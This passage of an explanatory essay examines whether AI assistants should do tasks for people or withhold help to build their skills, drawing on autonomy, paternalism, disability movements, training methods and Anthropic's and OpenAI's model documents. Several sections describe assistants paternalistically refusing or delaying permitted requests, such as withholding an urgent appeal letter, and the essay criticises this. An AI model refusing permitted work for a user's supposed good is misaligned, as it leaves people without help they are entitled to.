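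Learning rates of 2 to 10 per cent are plausible at first, but they don't stay constant. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* followed pupils in China practising individual notes. The average share they got right rose from 0.656 on the first practice to 0.704 on the fifth and 0.727 on the thirtieth. Each early repetition closed almost 4 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, but the average over all thirty was less than 1 per cent. The later gains may partly reflect weaker pupils giving up. If the rate stayed at 4 per cent, practice in the small model would break even after about nine later tasks.

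### Will people still need the skill?

The break-even figures include only tasks done without the assistant. If the assistant is always available, practice is never worthwhile in the small model unless the person becomes better than the assistant or values the skill for another reason. An hour-long outage hardly matters when a letter is due in two weeks, but it matters a great deal at 11:30 p.m. on the day the letter is due. People also lose access to the assistant when they sit an exam or argue with an insurer by phone.

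Even with the assistant available, people may need the old skill to notice its mistakes. Denton and colleagues argue that AI may erode the expertise people need to supervise it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that senior professionals direct AI well because they developed their judgement before they had AI.

The small model can include this by assuming that when the assistant fails, the person's chance of noticing and fixing the mistake equals their own skill. Someone who has delegated ten tasks then succeeds on 93 per cent of later tasks with the assistant, compared with 98 per cent for someone who has practised. Practice makes up for its initial disadvantage after about 50 later tasks, even if the assistant is always available. It would take longer with a more accurate assistant. Checking may also be easier than writing. The adult with ADHD can probably recognise a wrong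 policy number without ever having written an appeal.

### What people do with the time they save

These calculations leave out the time people save by delegating. Caosun and Aral suggest that a programmer who delegates routine code might get better at designing systems, and that such gains could outweigh the loss. Contractor and Reyes's students seem to have gained in this way by writing less and reading more. In the small model, if the time saved on each task is worth a tenth of a success, practice breaks even after 6.2 later tasks instead of 4.3. Because of the speedup illusion, researchers should measure this time with a clock instead of asking people how much time they saved.

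People can also use the time to practise the same skill. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats delegation and deliberate practice as separate choices, so someone can delegate a task and later rework it by hand. The adult with ADHD could send the assistant's letter tonight and practise starting on something less urgent next week. This avoids the worst risk of practising under a deadline, which is losing money if they fail. But they would still have to start the practice next week, which may be just as hard.

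A person can also delegate the writing and still do the planning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) suggests that support early in a task, when people set goals and divide up the work, may keep them engaged. A model for executive function would therefore need at least two skills, one for planning and one for writing. In Huang and Vishnoi's version with two skills that fade at different rates, small differences at the start could still lead to very different outcomes.

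### Measurements that would fix the parameters

Researchers could replace the invented numbers with measurements from people who use an assistant for months:

| What the models need | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|
| Starting skill | Give people several randomly chosen tasks to do alone |
| Learning from practice | Repeat the test after a known number of practised tasks, and again after a gap |
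| Loss from delegation | Randomly assign some people to delegate, then give them the same test |
| The assistant's success rate | Score its work on the same tasks, before and after the person checks it |
| Changes in reliance | Record the share of tasks people delegate each month, along with their results |
| Need for the skill | Count the tasks people have to do without the assistant |
| Value of the time saved | Time the tasks and record what people do instead |

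Tests of unaided skill have to use randomly chosen tasks, because people who work alone only on what they find easy will seem more skilled than they are. Caosun and Aral propose randomly varying how much people within a firm use AI and testing their unaided performance at the start and every six months.

Researchers may not need a separate learning rate for every person. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course and found that students started with very different levels of knowledge, but their learning rate hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics. Assuming the same of people with brain injuries would be risky, because their impairments may affect learning itself.

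Huang and Vishnoi show with made-up data how to use such measurements. Over four periods, a person's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while the share of tasks they delegate rises from 20 to 38 per cent, and the AI's skill is 0.80. From these figures, Huang and Vishnoi estimate Δ at about 2.4 and κ at about 4.6. With those values, a person with a skill of 0.70 who delegates more than about 10 per cent of their tasks is on the low-skill side of the boundary, so the model predicts that they will keep losing skill unless something changes. If real people on both sides of the boundary later did equally well without AI, that would count against the model.

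## Arguments about autonomy, dependence and paternalism

Measurements like these can show how much skill someone loses by delegating, but not whether the loss matters or whether an assistant may refuse a request in order to prevent it. Those questions depend largely on autonomy. Philosophers usually use the word to mean governing one's own life, which people can do while others do much of the work, though in everyday speech it often means managing without help.

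### Competence and choice

One argument for building people's abilities is that the freedom to choose is worth little to someone who can't act on the choice:

1. People govern their own lives only if they can carry out what they decide.
2. Nearly everything they might decide takes some planning and follow-through.
3. People who always hand over planning and follow-through may lose these abilities or never develop them.
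4. Developers who value autonomy should therefore make assistants that sometimes help people practise, even when finishing the task would be faster.

Self-determination theory, an influential psychological theory of motivation, gives this argument some support. In this theory, autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people) are basic needs. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, note that people can suffer when any of these needs goes unmet, even if their behaviour looks successful. For example, someone whose appeals all succeed could still feel incapable.

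The best reply is that the first premise is true only if "can" includes "can with help". A company director who dictates her letters governs her own life as much as one who types them. Jang and colleagues separate autonomy from independence for this reason. People can choose to rely on others and remain autonomous. They can also be independent without being autonomous if they have no choice but to manage alone. The adult with ADHD would be in that position if the assistant answered tonight's request only with questions.

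This reply is less convincing for the ability to judge the assistant's help. A person who can't decide what to hand over or notice when the result is wrong is hardly directing the assistant. The argument therefore gives good reason to protect a few general abilities, but little reason to protect letter-writing.

### Judgement that goes unused

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related argument about moral skills, which would include knowing when to apologise or how to break bad news. People develop these skills through practice, as machinists once developed theirs. Automation made the machinists' skills less valuable, and Vallor argues that newer technologies could similarly cause "moral deskilling" by depriving people of practice. Because practical wisdom depends on moral skills, losing them would affect much more than the delegated tasks.

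Charles Ess, who writes about the ethics of technology, thinks that large language models are already undermining people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues. Denton and colleagues add that people who consistently consult AI instead of reflecting may gradually stop trusting their own intuition. Both concerns are plausible, but the evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence on fractions or programming.

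But people may get their practice elsewhere, or even from the assistant. Vallor accepts that technology could also improve moral skills. Someone about to send a furious message might learn from a calmer draft, especially if the assistant points out which sentence would have hurt the reader. How much practice people lose also depends on what they delegate. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that people still feel a piece of work is theirs when they keep control of its main ideas.

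Vallor's argument is a weak objection to having an assistant write an insurance appeal, because an appeal involves few moral decisions. It applies better to someone who has an assistant word every apology.

### Exposure to a provider

People who can't manage without an assistant are left without help if the service fails, and they have to accept its provider's terms. The provider can raise the price, withdraw the product or change how it behaves, and could also use the assistant to influence what people buy or believe. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, consider this power over people a loss of freedom even if the provider never uses it, much as a servant with a kind master is still at the master's mercy.

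*Instrumental succession* (2026) describes human and AI thinking as already merging, on terms set by "a small number of powerful individuals and organizations".

The danger is greater when people lose a skill without noticing. In *Depending on Independence*, a disabled researcher recorded their own use of assistive technology. According to a summary of the paper, a device for moving from wheelchair to bed eroded a hard-won physical skill without the researcher noticing. Smart thermostats also failed in winter, which could have been dangerous. But early speech recognition software had the unintended benefit of retraining the researcher's handwriting.

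One reply is that everyone depends on suppliers. Jang and colleagues point out that a person who gets around "independently" in a power wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and maintenance. People prepare for power cuts by buying a torch, and they expect the government to regulate the power company, but they rarely learn to live without electricity. Users of an AI assistant could similarly keep their own copies of letters and deadlines, have a second assistant available, or know someone to call.

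Avoiding AI may also just replace one kind of dependence with another. If the person with the brain injury relies on a sister to write letters, they depend on her patience and free time. An assistant might make the person less dependent on any one source of help, provided the sister is still willing to step in.

The argument therefore supports having a backup, but the backup doesn't have to be the person's own skill. At 11:30 p.m., a second assistant would be more useful to the adult with ADHD than a course in letter-writing. No company can withdraw a skill, but people can lose one through injury or illness, and some people can't acquire it at all.

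### Aids as part of the mind

All of these arguments treat the assistant as separate from the person. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that this can be a mistake.

Clark and Chalmers's first example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape equally fast, we would probably call the process thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to describe it differently when it happens on a screen.

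Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler calls more contentious. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

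Applied to an assistant, the argument is:

1. Whether something belongs to a person's mind depends on what it does, not on where it is.
2. A reliable aid can do the work of memory or planning.
3. A reliable aid can therefore be part of the person's own ability.

If this is right, a test of unaided performance leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure, and withdrawing an assistant for someone's own good becomes more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the thesis implies for a right to mental integrity.

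But not every aid counts as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers describe four features of Otto's notebook that make the case for including it convincing, although they are unsure whether the last is necessary. An assistant that keeps a list of deadlines has more of these features than one that writes letters.

| Otto's notebook | Assistant storing deadlines the person entered | Assistant composing a new letter |
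|---|---|---|
| He consults it whenever it is relevant | Yes, if checking it is a habit | Only if the person uses it for most letters |
| He can get at the information easily | Yes, except during outages | Yes, except during outages |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | Usually | Unwise without checking |
| He consciously accepted the information earlier | Yes | No, because the text is new |

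*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for cases like the letter. It coins the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person deliberately creates and a process that extends beyond the person.

The third feature, automatic trust, makes reliance on AI harder to defend. The more automatically people trust an assistant, the stronger the case for counting it as part of their minds, but the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong address and walks to 51st Street without hesitating.

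A stronger reply to the extended mind argument is that an aid can be part of someone's mind and still be vulnerable in ways the brain is not. Clark and Chalmers answer that brains also fail, for instance when people are asleep or drunk, so an aid only has to be generally available when needed. That answer covers outages but not a company's control over the aid. A company can revise an AI assistant overnight, which it cannot do to the notebook Otto writes himself. Clark and Chalmers also accept that the abilities people always carry with them are of interest in their own right. A teacher can therefore accept their account of Otto and still want to know what a student can write without an assistant.

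### Independence as control

The independent living movement reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. Disabled activists led by Ed Roberts, who was paralysed by polio, started it in Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s. They objected to a system in which professionals decided how disabled people should live.

*IL and Traditional Paradigms*, a table that the researcher Gerben DeJong developed in 1978 and Maggie Shreve later expanded, compares rehabilitation with independent living. Rehabilitation aims for "maximum self-care" and paid employment, while independent living aims for control over acceptable options in everyday life. ILRU's (2005) history of the independent living movement traces this emphasis on control partly to the consumer movement, which held that people who use goods and services should control the choices available to them.

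Suppose someone can either spend two hours getting dressed alone and then be too tired to go out, or get dressed in 15 minutes with an assistant's help and then go to work. Dressing alone is more independent if independence means self-care, but getting help is more independent if it means control, provided the person chose the help. Roberts, for example, took conference calls while attendants got him ready.

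*Independent living with Duchenne muscular dystrophy and home mechanical ventilation* studied 21 men in Japan with a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. They received an average of 12.8 hours of help a day. Twelve worked at independent living centres, four were activists, and all were content with their lives despite the difficulties. Their experience shows that people can receive extensive help and still direct their own lives. But these men had managed to leave a sanatorium and live at home, so their contentment doesn't show how others would fare. Fifteen also relied on unpaid volunteers, which left them vulnerable to losing help, much like people who depend on one AI provider.

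The same reasoning applies to the appeal letter. If the person with the brain injury would need a whole afternoon to write it and would rather spend that time with friends, an assistant that writes the letter gives them more control over their life.

DeJong himself described the main difficulty with this argument in *The challenge of middle age for the Independent Living Movement* (1988). The movement's early leaders mostly had physical disabilities and wanted others to see them as competent and self-directed. He writes that people with a reduced capacity for self-direction, including some with brain injuries, threatened that image. When they joined independent living programmes, professionals or anxious parents often tried to take charge.

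An attendant who helps with dressing carries out a decision the person has already made, whereas an assistant that helps with planning may influence the decision. If someone has trouble setting goals or noticing mistakes, their control may amount to little more than approving whatever the assistant suggests.

This is a serious objection to treating planning help exactly like physical help, but it doesn't justify taking the decision away from the person. Few people lack self-direction entirely. The person with the brain injury may be unable to organise a letter but still know that they want the insurer to pay for physiotherapy. An assistant can ask what they want and organise the letter for them. Some people will also want training. DeJong notes that people with brain injuries and their advocates challenged the movement's dislike of transitional living programmes, which help people prepare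 to live more independently.

### Interdependence

Some researchers who design technology for disabled people now question whether independence should be the main goal. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) draws attention to how people create access together, and to disabled people's often overlooked contributions to it. Bennett, Brady and Branham offer interdependence as a complement to independence and "not a prescription", so their paper doesn't establish that helping is better than teaching.

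Working together can also lead to independence later. Jang and colleagues describe a study of blind people and their sighted partners in which some pairs prepared together so that the blind partner could later act alone. In the same study, even help that people needed sometimes frustrated them. They also review research in which some wheelchair users preferred a carer to do a task because using the technology wasn't worth the effort.

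Jang and colleagues analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that many treated autonomy as another word for independence. They propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They classify situations by whether people work alone or with others and by who sets the terms. Applied to the appeal letter, their scheme might look like this:

| | The person sets the terms | Someone else sets the terms |
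|---|---|---|
| Working alone | The student switches the assistant off to practise | The assistant refuses to write the letter, so the adult with ADHD has to manage alone |
| Working with help | The person with the brain injury chooses the argument and has the assistant write it up | The assistant replaces the person's argument with one it rates more highly |

Jang and colleagues use the term "dependence" for both situations on the right. On this view, an assistant that withholds help to make someone more independent can make them dependent on its decision about whether to help.

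The scheme doesn't show which option a person should choose. The idea of interdependence also fits an AI assistant only partly, because Bennett, Brady and Branham's frame includes mutual giving and receiving, and an assistant doesn't need anything from its user in the way a friend does. A friend who helps with the letter may also notice that the writer hasn't been sleeping. In *The Care Work of Access*, Bennett, Rosner and Taylor criticise work on AI and assistive technology for often putting task completion first. An assistant that finishes the letter may therefore replace less of a friend's help than it seems to.

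### Withholding help for someone's own good

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. It can occur even when the aim is independence. *The group home as moral laboratory* describes a shopping trip in the Netherlands, where a support worker told Erdem, a man with an intellectual disability, to pick the forks he wanted. He chose some, but she decided on a larger size. He asked for two, and she suggested four in case he had visitors. When he repeated that he wanted two, she hesitated and bought four.

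An assistant that would normally write a letter, but refuses only because practice would be good for the user, is overriding the user's judgement about their own life. One could argue that this is no more paternalistic than a friend declining to write the letter, since the assistant doesn't force the user to do anything and the user can often get the letter elsewhere. But a friend has other things to do, and the assistant has no such reason. Refusing interferes less than buying Erdem's forks does, but the reason for it is the same.

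An assistant's refusal to do a task may not be paternalistic if its purpose is not just to protect the person from their own choices. For example, a school that wants to grade students' own work fairly might set up an assistant to give only hints, even if students dislike the rule.

Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice may be uninformed or not really voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. A hard paternalist would stop them even if they knew the danger and had freely chosen to take the risk.

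A soft approach with the student would be to mention that the exam requires a letter written without AI, and then respect the student's decision. Giving only this information may not count as paternalism. Refusing to write the letter for the adult with ADHD would be hard paternalism if they had said they understood what they might lose and still wanted it.

The case against hard paternalism is strong. Adults are generally entitled to make decisions that mainly affect themselves, including bad ones. The assistant also knows little about the user's circumstances and may be wrong about what would benefit them. If it refuses to help an adult with ADHD with an appeal tonight, that person loses the appeal and probably learns nothing.

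The best reply is that people's requests don't always reflect what they want overall, as with the chess players who kept pressing a button they knew was bad for their chess. Developers also have to set some default. These are good reasons to choose defaults carefully, but they don't justify a default that users can't change. If a student can get the full letter by saying "just write it", starting with a question delays them by a few seconds.

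Denton and colleagues accept that aiming for users' long-term good raises the problem of paternalism, partly because ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values, which would at least let users object.

### Rules people set for themselves

People can avoid much of this problem by asking an assistant in advance to withhold help. A student might say, "Make me try first." Philosophers sometimes call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him.

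If a student asks an assistant to withhold answers and later demands one, the assistant can refuse. The refusal rests on the student's earlier consent rather than on the assistant's opinion of what is good for students.

But the later request can be better informed. The student may have fallen ill or discovered that the exercise is due in ten minutes. Two weeks before the deadline, the adult with ADHD might reasonably have told the assistant not to write the appeal for them. If the assistant still followed that instruction tonight, the person could lose the money. Ulysses' crew knew what danger the ropes were for, but an assistant often can't tell whether someone is giving in to temptation or facing an emergency.

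A commitment that limits the assistant's help should therefore be easy to understand and possible to cancel. It could apply to one course or one kind of letter, and end on a date the person chooses. If the person cancels early, the assistant could wait ten minutes before lifting the limit. This would discourage cancelling on impulse, although even ten minutes may be too long just before a midnight deadline.

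### What makes a desire one's own

Advance commitments raise the question of which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. One person addicted to a drug may want it but wish they didn't, while another is content to want it. Frankfurt thought people identify with the desires they want to act on, so the reluctant addict is moved by a desire that is in some sense not their own.

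Gerald Dworkin similarly understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. In his early work, he also required that this reflection be free of influences such as manipulation and deception.

These theories explain the idea of endorsed reliance, and some AI companies now use similar wording. A person who has an assistant write every letter for 30 years can be fully autonomous if they have thought about the arrangement and are happy with it. By this standard, the amount of help matters less than whether the person would defend relying on it.

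One problem is that people can repeat others' prejudices when they reflect. Suppose the parents of the adult with ADHD always treated asking for help as laziness. On reflection, this person might disapprove of using an assistant, even though it lets them keep their job and see more of their friends. It isn't obvious that this disapproval is more their own than their wish for help.

People also misjudge what they will need. Someone may be content never to learn how to argue with an insurer, and then have to do it in a phone hearing. The students in the Turkish mathematics experiment did not realise that they had learned less, so their approval of the chatbot would have been based on a false belief. Better information helps, but nobody can fully predict which skills they will want in ten years. A person's endorsement can therefore justify respecting their choice, but it does not show that the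 choice will turn out well.

Dependence can change what people endorse. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides that the grapes are sour once it can't reach them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe how people adapt their preferences to what is possible. Someone who has forgotten how to write a good letter may decide that the skill was never worth having. They may also be right, because after three years of using an assistant they know more about life with one than they did at the start.

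The philosopher John Christman proposes looking at how the desire developed, and whether the person would object if they paid attention to that process. An assistant that keeps records could help people notice the process. Suppose someone said in January that they wanted to keep writing their own letters. In July, the assistant could mention that it had written their last 12 letters and ask whether they were happy with that. If they say yes, the assistant should accept the answer, because people are allowed to change their minds.

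The most practical problem is that an assistant usually has to guess what someone would endorse, and it is especially likely to guess wrong about a disabled user. It might assume that someone with a brain injury must want to regain every lost ability, or that they can't learn and need everything done for them. Both assumptions are common among people without disabilities, who wrote much of the text assistants learn from. In *Independent Living as a state of mind*, DeJong warned that only disabled people can check such assumptions, and that without that check, professionals may adjust them to suit their own interests.

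What a person says should therefore count for more than a guess about what they would say after reflection. The support worker may have been right that Erdem would have visitors and need more forks, but Erdem had given his answer twice. When someone hasn't stated a preference, the assistant can ask, and it should remember the answer, because someone who struggles to get started shouldn't have to justify wanting help every time.

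### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disagreements, but not all, would disappear if researchers measured how quickly people learn and forget, how often assistants fail, and how often people need to work without one.

| Disagreement | What evidence could settle | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether delegation weakens judgement | Whether people judge worse after months of using an assistant | How much this matters if their decisions turn out well |
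| Whether it is safe to depend on a provider | How often the service fails and whether backups work | Whether a power that the provider never uses is still a loss of freedom |
| Whether help makes people more independent | What people do with the time and energy they save | Whether doing something oneself is valuable for its own sake |
| Whether an assistant may withhold an answer | Whether people are later glad that it did | Whether later gratitude justifies overriding an earlier request |

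The dispute about the extended mind is partly about how to use words such as "belief" and "ability". Clark and Chalmers recommend their broader use of "belief" because it explains behaviour more simply. Someone could accept every fact about Otto's behaviour and still prefer to say that he has a poor memory and a good notebook.

Most of the disagreement about the student is factual. Nearly everyone accepts that a writing exercise should teach writing, so the question is which kind of help does that best. Facts are less able to settle the disagreement about the person with the brain injury. A therapist and an advocate for independent living might agree that ten more afternoons of practice would let this person write appeals alone, but still disagree about whether that is a good use of the time. The person who would have to do the practice has the best claim to decide.

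## Ways to build the preference into an assistant

When people don't say how much help they want, an assistant still has to choose. Developers can describe in words how it should choose, or write a formula for it to maximise. They can also leave part of the choice to settings that each user controls.

### Why ratings miss later effects

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. In the standard version, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores:

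chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 80 per cent of raters prefer a finished appeal letter to a list of questions, the letter's score is about 1.4 points higher than the list's. The score doesn't change if a student who received the letter fails an exam a month later, because the raters had already chosen. The three letter writers typed the same words, so without further context each possible reply gets the same score for all three. If most raters imagine an adult with a deadline, the student gets the answer that suits that adult.

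Developers assume that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time, a problem that Denton and colleagues at Google call "alignment myopia". A rater can see immediately that a finished task saves effort, but not whether the user's abilities will grow or shrink over the next six months. A rater who knows that the user is a student might still prefer a hint, so ratings can include a guess about these later effects.

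Measuring later doesn't solve the problem if developers measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites. Their developers moved from counting clicks to measuring longer-term value, but mostly measured whether people kept coming back. Someone who can no longer write a letter alone will often come back to an assistant, so training it to increase return visits could reward deskilling.

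Researchers can get better measurements by following people for months with diaries or repeated surveys, but such studies are slow, expensive and hard to run on a large scale. Many other things also influence people who use AI, so it is difficult to link a change to one habit of the assistant. The results usually arrive after developers have trained the model. Denton and colleagues' evidence of lasting harm includes short experiments and the interviews with radiation staff, so their case that ratings miss later effects is stronger than their case that those effects are usually bad.

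They also warn developers against overcorrecting by replacing users' immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare". They want developers to balance several objectives over time, but don't propose a formula for doing so.

### Claude's constitution

Some developers also train models on written principles, which makes them less dependent on ratings. Denton and colleagues object that these methods still generally judge one answer at a time. But a principle, unlike a rating of a single answer, can mention the future.

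Anthropic uses such a document, *Claude's Constitution*, to train its assistant, Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. They worry that a model may learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule than its developers intended. For example, if Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A rule that Claude must always ask a question before writing a letter could have a similar effect.

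In the version of the constitution on Anthropic's website in late November 2026, Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. They accept reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. In effect, Claude should do the task unless it has evidence that the person wants or needs something else.

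Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They tell it not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. On this view, an assistant that declines to write a letter so that the user can practice has to count the missing letter as a drawback.

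### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and the company reorganised the document again on 29 October. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

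Human agency is one of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added defaults on supporting agency, and guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

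In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume by default that users' long-term goals included "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". If a conversation seemed to conflict with someone's long-term goals, the model was supposed to mention this briefly and then respect the person's decision. This instruction had the lowest level of authority, so context alone could override it. For example, someone who wrote "I need this by midnight" would not also have had to ask the model not to teach them.

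One example in that version was less respectful. A user who is tired of missing out on promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The user's goals of saving for a home and having a stable income are in the model's memory. In the reply OpenAI approved of, the model holds off on drafting the letter and suggests other options. OpenAI classed simply writing the letter as a violation. A reminder of the user's goals is useful, but the model could have given it in two sentences above the finished letter. If an assistant treated the adult with ADHD the same way because they had once said they wanted to write their own letters, it could use up the last hour before the deadline.

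Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The older defaults are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its exact current wording. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A better test would be someone who asked last month to practise but now has an appeal due tonight.

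OpenAI puts more trust in written defaults than Anthropic does. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't tell a model which trade-offs to make between values, and that written defaults let people predict what a model will do and object if they disagree. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, but think it handles unforeseen situations better.

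### The three letters under both documents

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably want similar replies to the three letter writers, and would leave similar questions to the model.

| Letter writer | Reply that fits both documents | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with ADHD, appeal due tonight | Write the letter now, and keep any comment about the future short | Whether an earlier wish to practise still applies tonight |
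| Student with a writing exercise | Coach the student if they want to learn or the school has asked for coaching | Whether this is an exercise at all |
| Person with a brain injury, two weeks left | Follow the person's choice, and perhaps offer to build a routine | Whether practice would be useful or just exhausting |

Of the three users, the student is the most likely to get the wrong help. "Write my overdue insurance appeal letter" sounds like an urgent request from an adult, so a model given only these words will probably write the letter. It could add one sentence offering to coach the user if the letter is for a class. The other two would need almost no time to read that sentence, and adding it fits OpenAI's 2025 advice that a model should usually attempt the task and say what information would improve the answer.

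A school can build in the preference more reliably by configuring the assistant itself. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade student hints but no solutions. When the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model keeps guiding the student, because developers' instructions outrank users'. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does for users if there is plausibly a legitimate reason.

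Neither company tells its models how to weigh saving someone an evening against building a skill they might need in a year, so Claude still has to guess what the person would endorse on reflection. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. A developer who wants a more definite trade-off can write it as a formula.

### A cost for each prompt

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands, and the system estimates which step they have reached. If they seem stuck, it can play a general prompt or a more specific one, or call a caregiver.

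The camera can't show whether someone who has stopped moving is confused or just taking their time. The system therefore keeps a running estimate of things it can't see, such as how well the person responds to prompts. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when the true situation is uncertain. In simplified form, the system chooses the actions that maximise:

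expected total of (value of completed steps − cost of the help given)

More intrusive help carries a larger penalty, and calling the caregiver carries the largest. The system therefore does better by waiting if the person is likely to continue alone. The table applies the formula to a single step with invented numbers, counting completion of the step as worth 10 points.

| Action | Cost | Chance that person A completes the step | Score for A | Chance that person B completes the step | Score for B |
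|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30% | 3.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| General prompt | 1 | 50% | 4.0 | 90% | 8.0 |
| Specific prompt | 2 | 80% | 6.0 | 95% | 7.5 |
| Call the caregiver | 6 | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 4.0 |

The best action is a specific prompt for A and a general one for B, who needs less help. But if a designer who values independence multiplies all the penalties for helping by four, the scores for A become 3 for waiting, 1 for a general prompt, 0 for a specific prompt and −14 for calling the caregiver. The system then waits, and A fails to complete the step 70 per cent of the time. A penalty on help can therefore reward an assistant for withholding help that someone needs, and the system would record few interventions, as if little help had been needed.

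A small trial suggests that a sensible balance is possible. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of one version with six people. With the system on, participants with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more steps without a caregiver's help and needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with a caregiver. The trial measured independence from the caregiver, not from the system. Independence from the caregiver is a sensible aim for people with dementia, who are unlikely to relearn the routine, but a teacher would learn very little about a student from the same measure.

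The formula can handle the appeal letters only if someone sets the values correctly, and the assistant still has to find out whether the adult with ADHD or the student is asking. Tonight's appeal is worth a lot of money to the adult, so the finished letter would score best even with a large penalty on help. The student gets almost no value from a finished exercise, so a small penalty would be enough to favour a hint.

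### Help that decays unless errors return

The handwashing system charges for help, but nothing in its formula makes help fade over time. Engineers who build rehabilitation robots have a method for this, called assist-as-needed control. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a version from a cost that combines the person's error with the robot's effort:

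cost = (next error)² + λ × (next help)²

The number λ sets how much the designer wants to avoid helping. Minimising this cost leads to a simple rule for updating the help after every step the person takes:

next help = f × current help + g × latest error

Here f is less than 1, so help shrinks when errors are small, and g sets how strongly help grows after a mistake. If f is 0.8 and the person makes no errors, help falls to about a third of its original level after five steps (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

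Emken and colleagues tested the rule with ten unimpaired people. A robot disturbed the movement of one leg while they walked on a treadmill, which created an artificial impairment that they had to learn to overcome. The robot's assistance prevented large errors while they learned. At first, the controller could not withdraw its help completely because it treated the normal variation in healthy people's steps as error. Assistance faded to zero once the researchers made the controller ignore that variation.

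They also showed that the robot must reduce its help faster than the learner reduces their effort, because people also tend to do less when errors are small. Suppose a person's effort follows the same kind of rule as the robot's help and responds to errors as strongly. Once both settle, each does a share of the work proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − f). If f is 0.9 for the person and 0.95 for the robot, these values are 10 and 20, so the robot permanently does two-thirds of the work. If the robot's f is 0.5 instead, its value is 2 and it does only a sixth.

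An assistant could fade its help with letters in this way, which would be safer than a fixed schedule for people like the NeuroPage participants who needed reminders for longer. For the person with the brain injury, it could write less of each draft as long as the letters went well, and more after one went badly. It would also have to avoid treating normal variation, such as an unusual but effective opening, as an error.

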